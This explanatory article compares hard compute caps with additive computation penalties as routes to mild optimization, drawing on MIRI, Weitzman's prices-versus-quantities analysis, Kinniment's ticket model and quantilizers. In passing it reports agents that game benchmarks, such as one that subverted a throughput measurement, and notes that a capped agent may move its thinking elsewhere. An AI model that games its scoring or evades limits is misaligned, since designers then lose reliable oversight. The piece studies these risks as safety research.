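# Hard compute budgets and additive computation penalties in agent objectives

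## Background: two ways to limit how much an agent thinks

A hard compute budget and an additive computation penalty are two ways to limit how much an artificial agent computes before deciding. The budget sets a maximum number of steps, seconds or words of reasoning. The penalty sets no maximum but subtracts a little from the agent's score for each unit of computation. Engineers use both to save time and money. AI safety researchers also consider them because an agent that searches very hard for the best way to score well may find one its designer would hate.

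### Painting one car pink

The usual illustration comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink, hoping that it will stop after one car but fearing that it will fill the galaxies with pink cars.

Capping the score may not limit how much an agent does. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. Because the agent acts under uncertainty, it maximizes the expected score, which here equals the probability that at least one car is pink. It therefore ranks a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 above one that succeeds with probability 0.999, and it may rank a plan that adds spare pink cars, in case something happens to the original, higher still. Yudkowsky gives a general condition for this escalation: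 if for every plan there is a better-ranked one that takes one more erg of energy, the agent will use all the energy there is.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates the same problem with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broomstick must fill a cauldron before one o'clock, and its score reaches its maximum of 1 once the cauldron is 90% full. The goal covers only one cauldron and one morning, but the broomstick keeps adding water after a few buckets seem to have achieved it. It cannot be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras may be faulty or its memory may be wrong. Each extra bucket raises the probability that the cauldron is full by a tiny amount, so the broomstick continues until the workshop floods.

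Both agents are maximizers, meaning they pick the highest-scoring option available. Arbital's *Other-izing* notes that standard theory tends to assume such agents, although no real agent has the computing power to evaluate every possible action. The owner of the car wants mild optimization, which means getting the task done adequately without searching for the most extreme way to score well.

Lowering the required chance of success does not obviously limit an agent's effort. Suppose the agent may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, a rule that researchers call satisficing. It can stop early, but the rule doesn't require it to, since a plan that floods the workshop also meets the 95% threshold. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the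 example of a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would also meet the goal.

### Why hard search is dangerous

The danger comes from a misspecified objective, one that differs from what the designer wants, because its highest scores may be harmful. The broomstick would stop at some point if its score counted the ruined workshop as a loss. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

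A stronger search makes this worse. Taylor and colleagues imagine a program that learns a video game from its score alone. A weak learner plays more or less as the programmers intended, but a better one finds a glitch that yields enormous scores and then ignores the rest of the game. The better learner is therefore less likely to "win" in the sense the programmers had in mind.

Agents built on language models now provide real examples. *InferenceBench* (2026) scores agents on how much they speed up the software that serves a language model. One agent submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens per second (a token is a short chunk of text), but it had subverted the measurement without making the model any faster. The submission passed a quality check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6.

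That result comes from a single run. *SpecBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the amount of search, because it tracks reward hacking in coding agents step by step. Reward hacking means scoring well on the tests without doing the job the tests are meant to measure. More search did not reliably remove the problem, and severe cases often got worse as the search continued. Longer searches gave the agents more chances both to write better programs and to find hacks. Which effect is larger depends on how closely the tests match real use, so the finding does not show that long searches are harmful in general.

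The case for a limit looks clearest in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers, a scoring model rates them, and the system returns the top-rated one. N is therefore a measure of computation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rises with N and then falls, as the search turns up wrong answers that the scoring model rates highly. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern, both in search at answer time and in training against an imperfect score. If quality peaks at a moderate amount of search, one obvious option is to stop there. Another is to fix the scoring. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes it more pessimistic and reports that accuracy then keeps improving as N grows.

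### The two designs

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let U be the objective, the score the agent tries to make as high as possible before any charge for computation. Where outcomes are uncertain, U stands for the expected score. Let C be the computation the agent uses, in whatever unit suits the case: steps, guesses, tokens or seconds. The two designs are then:

Hard budget: maximize U subject to C ≤ B

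Additive penalty: maximize U − λC

B is the budget, the most computation the agent may use. λ (lambda) is the penalty rate, the number of points each unit of computation takes off the agent's score.

In the pink car example, with invented numbers, ten steps of thinking yield a plan that works with probability 0.999, and ninety more yield one that works with probability 0.9999. An agent with a budget of 50 steps uses the first plan, and one with a budget of 100 uses the second. With a penalty instead, the agent weighs the gain of 0.0009 against the penalty for ninety more steps, so it stops after ten steps if λ is above 0.00001 and continues if λ is below that. If λ is above about 0.1, the penalty for even the ten-step plan exceeds its gain, so the agent leaves the car alone.

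"At most B" can also mean two things when an agent does its job many times. A per-run cap applies to every run. An average budget limits only the mean over many runs, so the agent may think less on easy cases and more on hard ones. With an average budget of 50 steps, an agent facing a hundred cars could use 10 steps on each of ninety and 410 on each of the other ten. A per-run cap of 50 would rule out the ten long runs.

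*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows that when an agent incurs a fixed penalty per computation, the number of computations in a single run can differ greatly from the average. The agent must choose among several options and can run simulations to learn how good each one is. It maximizes the expected value of its final choice minus the total penalty for its simulations. The paper proves that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it knew everything about its options. If that value is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.001 per simulation, the agent runs at most 200 simulations on average.

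An individual run may have no such bound. In one of their examples, the agent knows that one option succeeds half the time and that the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, but not which. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the agent keeps simulating the uncertain option for as long as successes and failures stay nearly level. The probability that they stay nearly level falls quickly as the run gets longer but never reaches zero, so a run can last any length of time. Hay and colleagues add that a designer can combine the penalty with a deadline or a budget, in which case the agent also has to keep track of how much time or computation it has already used.

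### Where a limit can sit

The formulas don't specify what enforces the penalty or the cap. One possibility is to build it into the agent's own objective, so that the agent takes it into account when deciding whether to think further. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the standard formal version, in which thinking is a sequence of decisions. Each computation updates the agent's beliefs and earns a negative reward equal to its penalty, and one action ends the deliberation and lets the agent act on its current beliefs.

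A developer can also limit thinking through the training reward. The developer scores each attempt, subtracts λ times the number of tokens, and uses a learning algorithm to reinforce whatever led to higher reward. The trained system may think briefly because doing so increased its reward in training, without having any estimate of λ. The penalty no longer applies after training, so whether the system still thinks briefly in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

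The limit can also sit outside the agent, in a machine that counts steps and halts the program at B. Taylor and colleagues give the example of computer games, whose makers restrict how deeply the artificial players can search so that people have a chance of winning. The program's objective need not refer to computation. An agent that maximizes U under such a limit has good reason to do as much as it can before it is halted, and perhaps to have some of its thinking done elsewhere. External enforcement suits a cap better than a penalty, because a penalty affects only an agent or training process that responds to the score after the penalty is subtracted.

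### Where the ideas came from

Hay and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing computation to 1968, when the decision theorist J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much each would improve the decision. Good later defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility while "taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

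*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) splits the value of a computation into the value of the better decision it leads to and the loss from the computing itself, such as the harm to a patient who waits while a program works out a diagnosis. The net value of further computation is the improvement in the decision's value minus the additional loss.

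Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program for the board game Othello. The program treats each step of search as a decision with its own value. It keeps taking the step with the highest net value until no step is worth the computation it takes, then moves. A refined version, which Russell described in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), won six games to two against a conventional program that looked six moves ahead. Eight games are too few to show much about playing strength, but the refined program examined far fewer positions, about 76,000 compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

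The cap grew out of work by the same group of researchers. Russell and Subramanian credit the idea of bounded optimality to Horvitz and to Russell and Wefald. Bounded optimality defines the best agent as the one whose program does as well as possible on the machine it has.

All of this work assumed that the objective was correct. It penalized computation because delay was harmful, and a designer could in principle set the right penalty by estimating how much a minute's delay harms the patient. The safety proposal uses the same formula, but its penalty has to represent the danger of searching too well, which no doctor can quantify.

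MIRI's 2016 agenda posed mild optimization as an open problem. It compared the problem to regularization, the standard machine learning practice of adding a penalty so that a model does not fit its training data too closely, and to early stopping, which halts training for the same reason. Taylor and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried to penalize excessive optimization, and they thought the obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to measure it. Designers can at least measure computation, so it is a natural candidate for a proxy.

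Whether it is a good one depends on two questions. The first is whether a hard budget and an additive penalty lead an agent to the same behavior, in which case choosing between them is a matter of convenience. The second is whether either of them produces mild optimization, in which an agent paints the car and then stops.

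## One task with diminishing returns: how a budget becomes a price

The simplest agent to analyze has one decision to make, which is how long to think. Suppose that c units of thinking earn it a score of

U(c) = 100c / (c + 10)

The score is 50 after 10 units of computation and 90 after 90 units, and it approaches 100 but never reaches it. Each unit adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. With a hard budget of 10 units, the agent uses all 10 and scores 50, because every extra unit still raises the score.

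With an additive penalty, the agent maximizes U(c) − λc instead. The penalty rate λ now works as a price. The agent does best to continue while the next unit adds more than λ points and to stop once the gain has fallen to λ. The gain per unit is the slope of U, which is 1000/(c + 10)². Setting the slope equal to λ gives

c = √(1000/λ) − 10

With a penalty of 2.5 points per unit of computation, the agent uses 10 units and scores 50 points before the penalty, the same as with a budget of 10 units. Subtracting the 25-point penalty leaves a net score of 25.

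### From a price to a budget

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that any solution to a penalty problem also solves a budget problem. Suppose the agent's best choice under the penalty uses B units. If another choice had a higher U and used no more than B units, its penalty would be no larger, so its U minus the penalty would be higher and the agent would have picked it instead. The agent's choice therefore has the highest U possible with a budget of B.

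This argument does not require diminishing returns. It holds for any set of options, however the score varies among them. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though he warned that it does not find a solution to every problem. A designer who wants the agent to use B units of computation has to try different prices until the agent uses B. For some values of B, no price may work.

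### From a budget to a price

Diminishing returns guarantee that some price will make the agent choose the budgeted amount of thinking. At c = 10, the tangent line to U is 25 + 2.5c. Because U has diminishing returns, it never rises above this line, so after a charge of 2.5 per unit the agent can keep at most 25 points. Ten units leave it with exactly 25, so ten is the best choice at that price. The same construction works for any budget. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) gives the standard conditions for problems with many variables: the set of options has no gaps or dents, the score has diminishing returns, and resource use curves the opposite way or is linear.

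The matching price is the budget's shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the budget grows. Raising the budget from 10 to 11 lifts the score from 50 to about 52.4, which is close to the shadow price of 2.5 per unit. For smaller increases, the gain per unit gets closer to 2.5. At a budget of 90, the shadow price is only 0.1. If the score stopped rising after 60 units, a budget of 100 would have a shadow price of zero, because the agent would have no use for the last 40 units.

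Real tasks do not always have diminishing returns from the start. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a language model's accuracy on mathematics problems depends on the length of its reasoning. Very short attempts consistently failed. Past a threshold, accuracy rose sharply, then leveled off and sometimes fell. A budget that runs out early in the steep part of such a curve has no matching price, because any price low enough to make starting worthwhile also makes it worthwhile to continue past the budget. A budget can also lack a matching price when an agent must choose from a short list of plans.

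The unit used to measure computation also matters for a penalty, though not for a cap. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* has an example that applies to an agent earning one point per unit of thinking, without limit. Capping its thinking at 4 units is the same as capping the square of its thinking at 16, or the square root at 2. With a penalty of an eighth of a point times the square of the units used, the agent stops at 4, but with a penalty proportional to the square root, it never stops, however large the multiplier, because its earnings eventually outgrow the penalty.

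### Why neither version is mild

An agent that stops at a score of 50 out of a possible 100 does so only because another unit of computation would raise its score by less than the penalty for using it. Though it may look restrained, it would continue if the penalty were slightly lower. The agent is still a maximizer under both formulas, so proving them equivalent does not show that either makes it mild.

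Suppose the broomstick that had to fill a cauldron spends ten units of thinking and finds two plans. One pours in a few buckets, and the other floods the workshop and makes a full cauldron slightly more certain. Both plans took the same thinking to find, so the penalty is the same for each and doesn't affect the choice between them. The broomstick therefore floods the workshop whether it has a budget or a penalty.

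A limit can still help if harmful plans take longer to find than useful ones. The designer then has to set it high enough for the agent to find useful plans but too low for it to find harmful ones.

### Setting the price

The formula for c shows how the agent responds to different prices:

| Price (λ) | Units of thinking | Score (U) | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
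| 2.5 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 99 | 98.01 |

At a price of 10 or more, the penalty for even the first moment of thinking is at least as large as the gain in score, so the agent does nothing. At a price of 0.001, it thinks for 990 units and comes within a point of the highest possible score, which is close to what it would do with no penalty. The calibration dilemma is that the price must be low enough for the agent to do something useful but high enough to keep it from acting as a maximizer.

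Whether a good price exists in between depends on facts the designer may not have. Suppose the designer needs a score of at least 50 and the search finds a harmful, high-scoring plan after 60 units. Then any price between about 0.2 and 2.5 works. If the search found the harmful plan after 8 units, no price would work. A budget has the same problem, since no cap can allow 10 units and forbid 8. But a designer who has settled on 10 units can use that number as the cap, whereas finding the matching price also requires knowing the slope of U at that point.

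AI safety researchers met this dilemma earlier in work on impact penalties, which charge an agent for changing the world instead of for thinking. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the obvious remedy of starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes the task. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) explains that the designer might lower the penalty a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from inaction to danger. Some tasks may have no safe setting.

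With the curve above, computation rises smoothly as the price falls, so it cannot jump suddenly. Sudden jumps can easily happen when returns do not diminish. For example, an agent that earns one point per unit of computation without limit does no computation at a price of 1.01 and never stops computing at a price of 0.99. The safety of lowering the price gradually therefore depends on how well the designer knows the curve, and even on a smooth curve the designer has to notice the harm in time.

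In an experiment with simulated robots, a penalty coefficient that worked well for one robot failed for two others. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained robots to move forward while keeping the average force in their motors below 25% on the paper's scale. They compared several fixed penalty coefficients for force. Force is a different resource from computation, but its penalty enters the objective in the same way. A coefficient of 0.1 worked well for a four-legged robot called Ant, cutting its force from 36.7% to 16.6% while its reward fell only from 1,313 to 1,012. The same coefficient reduced the reward of another robot, HalfCheetah, from about 2,990 to roughly zero. On a humanoid robot it had almost no effect on force, which stayed at 28.5%, above the limit. The paper's own method sets the limit directly and lets the training algorithm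 adjust the coefficient until the robot meets it.

### When the stakes change

A price of 2.5 is equivalent to a budget of 10 only for this one known task. Suppose the task becomes a hundred times as important, so the designer multiplies U by 100. A price of 10, which used to stop the agent from thinking at all, now lets it think for 90 units, and a price of 2.5 lets it think for 190. An agent with a budget of 10 still uses 10 units, but to get the same result with a price, the designer would have to raise it from 2.5 to 250.

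This sensitivity is awkward because the scale of an objective is often arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change an agent's preferences among outcomes or how a capped agent behaves, but it changes how an agent with a penalty behaves unless the designer multiplies the price by 100 too. Wan and colleagues changed the scale of the estimated scores in a system that recalculates its price to fit a fixed total budget. The price moved in proportion, and accuracy hardly changed.

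Economists use the same difference to test whether human attention is limited by a fixed capacity or by a cost. If capacity is fixed, larger rewards can change what people attend to but not their total attention. If attention is costly, larger rewards should increase the total. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives this second prediction for a model of costly information, in which scaling up the payoffs makes choices more precise.

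*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) tested the fixed-capacity view on data from earlier experiments. In one, participants saw 100 balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned a chance of a cash prize, and as that chance rose from 5% to 95%, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. A price predicts this rise, unlike a fixed budget. Most of the other tasks gave similar results, but a task on judging the size of an angle gave no strong evidence against a fixed limit, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much with angles.

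An additive computation penalty lets an artificial agent think more when the stakes are higher, which is worrying if its objective is misspecified. If exploiting a flaw in the scoring would yield an enormous score, thinking about how to do so becomes more valuable. An agent that suspects such a flaw will therefore think more under the same penalty, just when the designer would want it to think less, whereas a hard cap limits its computation regardless of the stakes.

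### When the difficulty changes

The 10 in the denominator of U is the number of units the agent needs to reach a score of 50, so it measures how hard the task is. If it is raised to 40, an agent facing a price of 2.5 does no thinking, because even the first moment of thinking would add no more to its score than the penalty subtracts. If the agent has a budget of 10 instead, it still earns 20 points.

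The agent sometimes thinks more about a harder task. At a price of 2.5, it uses 7.5 units when the difficulty is 2.5, 10 units when it is 10, 7.5 units when it is 22.5, and none when it is 40. It thinks longest about tasks of middling difficulty because easy tasks need little work and hard ones gain too little from each unit. At a lower price of 0.1, it uses 90 units on the task of difficulty 10 and 160 on the task of difficulty 40. The price can therefore determine whether the agent abandons a hard task or works on it at length.

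*CODA* (2026), a method for training language models to match their reasoning to the difficulty of a question, assumes that extra computation helps at least as much on a harder question as on an easier one. Harder questions should therefore get larger budgets, which the paper re-expresses as lower prices per token. This is the shadow price again, calculated separately for each question. In the example here, the assumption holds only after 20 units, because before that the easier task gains more from further thinking.

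### One price for many tasks

A single price applied to many different tasks corresponds to a budget for average use, not a cap on each run. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have difficulty 10 and half have difficulty 40. At a price of 2.5, the agent uses 10 units on each easier task and none on the others, so it uses 5 units on average and its average score is 25. A cap of 5 units on every run produces scores of about 33 and 11, for an average of 22. Everett's argument applies to the whole collection of tasks, so no other allocation that averages 5 units per task can have an average score above 25.

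*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide how many times a language model should attempt each question before taking a majority vote. The designer sets a target for the average number of attempts, and the method looks for a price at which the best choices for each question, made separately, produce that average. Because total use can only fall as the price rises, repeatedly halving the range of possible prices gets close to the target. A small classifier learns to predict the resulting choices for new questions. On competition mathematics, with a target of three attempts, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 57.5% of questions correctly, compared with 53.4% when the same number of attempts or slightly more were assigned to questions at random.

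The gains are larger when computation is scarce. Wan and colleagues gave a language model an average of 256 tokens per problem on a balanced mixture of mathematics problems. The model answered 3.0% of the problems correctly when the tokens were divided equally and 14.6% when they were allocated using a single price. The improvement came from giving many hard problems no tokens and using those tokens on problems the model was more likely to solve. With an average of 2,048 tokens, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%.

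*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system whose users can specify either budgets for steps and tokens or what the paper calls "equivalent prices". Training limits the expected use of each resource, so the equivalence applies to averages over many questions. That suits someone who pays a monthly bill, but not a designer worried about a single unusually long run, because the average may stay low even when one occurs.

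### When the designer does not know the task

Economists have studied the choice between a price and a limit for half a century, mostly for pollution. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considered a regulator who can either order a firm to produce a set amount of clean air or pay it a fixed price per unit and let it choose the amount. If the regulator knows the costs and benefits, both methods give the same result under the usual curvature assumptions. But a regulator usually has to decide before learning what clean air will cost, while the firm can adjust once it knows the cost. The amount of clean air then varies if the price is fixed, and the cost of the last unit varies if the quantity is fixed.

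Weitzman worked out which method does better on average. Let σ² be the variance of the firm's marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit. Let s be the rate at which marginal cost rises with quantity, and h the rate at which marginal benefit falls. For small uncertainties, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

σ²(s − h) / 2s²

A price is better than a quantity when s exceeds h and worse when s is below h. If the cost is known, σ² is zero and the two methods do equally well.

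For an agent, computation plays the role of pollution. Cutting it lowers the agent's score but lets the designer avoid some harm. By the same rule, a cap is better if, as computation increases, the harm from an extra unit rises faster than the agent's gain from that unit falls. A price is better if the harm rises more slowly than the gain falls.

Suppose that on half of its tasks an agent gains 16 points per unit when it starts thinking, and on the other half 24, and that the gain per unit falls by 1 with each unit of thinking. The designer cannot tell the tasks apart. If thinking does a constant 10 points of harm per unit, for example through electricity costs, a price of 10 points per unit makes the agent use 6 units on the less rewarding tasks and 14 on the others, which is ideal. The best cap allows 10 units on every task and does worse by 8 points on average. Now suppose instead that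 the harm per unit is 2 points at 6 units, 10 points at 10 units and 18 points at 14 units. The best price is still 10 and the best cap still allows 10 units, but the cap now does better by 8 points on average, because on the more rewarding tasks the units beyond 10 add more harm than gain.

So a price suits a designer who is mainly worried about the cost of computation. A designer who believes that thinking is harmless up to some point and disastrous beyond it has reason to prefer a cap. Uncertainty about how harmful thinking is does not by itself favor either method, as long as the harm is unrelated to what the agent gains. But if extra thinking tends to be most harmful on the tasks where the agent gains most from it, the cap has a further advantage under Weitzman's analysis. This would happen if a flawed score rewarded harmful plans highly.

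The analogy is weak in one respect. The regulator counts the firm's costs as real costs to society, but the points an agent loses on a misspecified objective may be no loss to the designer. This weakens the case for a price, which has the advantage of letting the agent think more when it has more points to gain.

Weitzman found that prices work better when many producers with independent costs supply interchangeable goods, since a common price shifts production toward those who can produce cheaply. This is why a single price works so well for dividing tokens among mathematics problems. A single price helps less with safety, because ninety short runs do not make up for one that goes too far. Weitzman also thought that cautious planners would often choose quantities to avoid very bad mistakes. Where a firm's marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price leads it to produce far too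 much or far too little, as happened with the agent that earned one point per unit.

A designer can also use a price and a cap together. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price combined with limits on quantity can do at least as well as a price or a quantity alone, because each is a special case of the combination. With a price of 2.5 and a cap of 20, the agent from the start of the example thinks for 10 units about its ordinary task. When the stakes rise a hundredfold, it stops at 20 units instead of the 190 it would use under the price alone.

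## Paying for each guess or receiving a fixed number of guesses

After an agent thinks of a plan and estimates how good it is, it has to decide whether to look for a better one, usually without knowing how much more thinking will help. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) models this decision as a slot machine game. For a fixed payment, the machine prints a ticket with a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The player may buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. Each ticket represents a plan, and its number represents how well the plan would do the task. The payment represents the computation needed to find and evaluate one more plan.

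### When to stop buying

Call the price of a ticket λ and the best number so far b. The next ticket beats b with probability 1 − b. When it does, it beats b by (1 − b)/2 on average, which is half the distance that remains between b and 1. One more ticket is therefore worth

(1 − b)² / 2

and the player should buy it only if this is more than λ. Rearranging gives the stopping rule, which is to stop once

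b > 1 − √(2λ)

If one more ticket isn't worth buying, two or three more aren't either. The best number so far never falls, so the value of another ticket never rises.

| Price per ticket (λ) | Stop once the best exceeds | Average tickets bought | Average number cashed in | Average after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
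| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

At a price of 0.5 the player only breaks even, and at any higher price it buys nothing. At lower prices, each ticket passes the threshold with probability √(2λ), so the player buys 1/√(2λ) tickets on average. A designer therefore has to raise the price a hundredfold to make an agent search a tenth as much.

The average after the charge always equals the threshold. At a price of 0.005, a player holding a ticket of exactly 0.9 would do equally well, on average, by throwing it away and starting again. Economists call this threshold a reservation price. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that a rule based on reservation prices is also best when the searcher can choose among sources with different odds.

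### A maximizer that behaves like a satisficer

A player who takes the first ticket above 0.9 is satisficing, in the sense the economist Herbert Simon gave the word in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines satisficing as considering options until one meets a preset threshold, called the aspiration level. This is stricter than a rule that permits any plan above the threshold, because it also specifies when the agent stops looking.

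Simon proposed satisficing as a more realistic account of human choice than maximizing, but he knew that the two could coincide. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes an appendix to Simon's 1955 paper about someone selling a house who receives one offer a day from a known distribution. To maximize expected value, the seller sets an acceptance price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Later work on optimal search often arrived at rules of the same form. Simon doubted that the calculation was much use in practice because the seller would need almost complete information about future offers, which the ticket player is assumed to have.

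Kinniment's agent therefore always maximizes expected utility, but because its utility includes a penalty for searching, the best it can do is satisfice over plans. She wants such an agent because the penalty weakens the search that would otherwise exploit errors in the objective. The objective can penalize thinking because real agents are embedded, meaning that their thinking is a physical process in the world the objective describes, so some of the agent's effort to score well goes into restraining its own search. Alex Graves's adaptive computation time already uses a version of this penalty. A neural network's output sets the probability that it continues computing, and the training loss includes a penalty for the time it takes.

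The arrangement may also avoid a weakness of ordinary satisficers. As Arbital explains, a satisficer that can modify itself may accept becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer would also meet the threshold. The ticket agent has a reason not to make this kind of change. Suppose each ticket costs 0.005 and the agent considers rewriting itself to hold out for one above 0.99. The new version would cash in 0.995 on average but pay 0.5 for about 100 tickets, leaving 0.495, while the present rule leaves 0.9. Kinniment concludes that this kind of mildness might be stable by default, at least in her model. The calculation assumes that the new version would still pay for its tickets, and she expects that for any charge people could write down, some of the highest-scoring plans would evade it.

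A penalty on computation may lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent that must solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. Once it is fairly sure of them, the penalty for further checking is larger than what the checking adds to its score, so the agent does best to stop computing.

### Ten free guesses

An agent with a hard budget of ten tickets and no charge uses all ten, even if the first shows 0.97, because another might be better and can't lower its score. The best of n random tickets averages n/(n + 1), which for ten tickets is 10/11, or about 0.909. The agent that pays 0.005 a ticket also draws ten on average, but the ticket it cashes in averages 0.95. A capped agent would need 19 tickets to match that average.

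The agent that pays for each guess does better because it uses more guesses in the runs that need them. It stops after a single ticket one time in ten, and it draws more than ten in about 35% of runs. The capped agent keeps drawing even after it finds a good ticket and has to stop at ten even if it hasn't found one, so in about 35% of runs it ends up with a ticket of 0.9 or less. By Everett's argument, no rule that averages ten tickets a run can cash in more than 0.95 on average. However, the paying agent draws more than 50 tickets in about one run in 200.

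Combining a price per ticket with a cap works well here. With a price of 0.005 and a cap of ten tickets, the threshold stays at 0.9, because the expected gain from the next ticket doesn't depend on how many remain. The agent draws about 6.5 tickets on average and never more than ten. The ticket it cashes in is worth about 0.904 on average, almost as much as if it always drew ten.

### How much ten guesses can raise the risk

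For safety, the chance that the agent picks a disastrous plan matters more than the average ticket. Kinniment does not calculate this chance, but it can be derived from her model. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 is a plan that scores well but causes a disaster the score ignores. A single random guess then has a 0.1% chance of leading to disaster.

The agent can pick a disastrous ticket only if it has drawn one. If one ticket in a thousand is disastrous and the agent draws ten tickets on average, it draws an average of 0.01 disastrous tickets per run, so it picks one in at most 1% of runs. This holds for both a cap of ten guesses and a per-guess penalty that leads to an average of ten, provided that nothing the agent knows affects which ticket it draws next. Under either limit, any rare bad outcome is at most ten times as likely as it would be with one random guess.

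The worst case comes close to this bound. If the disastrous tickets have the highest numbers, the capped agent picks one whenever it draws one, which happens in just under 1% of runs. The penalized agent picks one in exactly 1% of runs. If the disastrous tickets score no better than the rest, the risk stays at 0.1% for both agents. An agent that could inspect every ticket without a cap or penalty would, in the worst case, pick a disastrous ticket every time.

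Ten times a small risk may still be too much, and the bound is useless if disasters are common. If one ticket in five were disastrous, the upper bound on the probability of disaster would be 200%. The designer needs some independent reason to believe that random plans are fairly safe.

### Quantilizers

The paying agent cashes in the first ticket above 0.9, so it is equally likely to cash in any ticket in the top tenth. Jessica Taylor, lead author on MIRI's 2016 agenda, had earlier proposed an agent that chooses this way, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from some top fraction q. With q equal to 0.1 it picks from the top tenth, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. In the ticket model, an agent that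 pays λ per guess is a quantilizer with q equal to √(2λ).

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's guarantee that, whatever harm the objective leaves out, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from following the base distribution, and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This holds because a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this limit as a lemma.

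Choosing the best of ten free tickets also makes no ticket more than ten times as likely, so it has the same guarantee. But Taylor proved that quantilizing has the highest expected score of any strategy with a given guarantee. Here, quantilizing has an expected score of 0.95, compared with 0.909 for choosing the best of ten.

A quantilizer also has less reason than an ordinary satisficer to build a maximizer. Building one may be an excellent way to reach a threshold, but MIRI notes that it need not be a good way to pick at random from the top tenth of plans. If the base distribution gives the plan "build a maximizer" a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

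The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires a particular ticket in each of three successive runs, and a random guess produces the required ticket once in 1,000 tries. With one random guess per run, the disaster would happen once in a billion attempts. Ten guesses per run can make each ticket ten times as likely and the disaster a thousand times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly.

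Another such situation arises when ordinary actions have very large effects, good and bad. If half of them do 100 points of hidden good and half do 100 points of hidden harm, following the base distribution does no net harm on average, but the top tenth by measured score might all be harmful. Assuming that the base distribution does only limited net harm, Carey finds that quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee when hidden harm can be arbitrarily large but hidden good is limited. If both can be arbitrarily large, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. If harm is limited but good is not, either copying the base distribution or maximizing outright gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

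Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a maximizer could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than the maximizers on the designer's measure in all three games. They did much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations in only one game, about a hopping robot, where the best quantilizer imitated the top 1%. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than that agent. The experiments therefore support the claim that quantilizers avoid the worst exploits more strongly than the claim that they improve on the people they copy.

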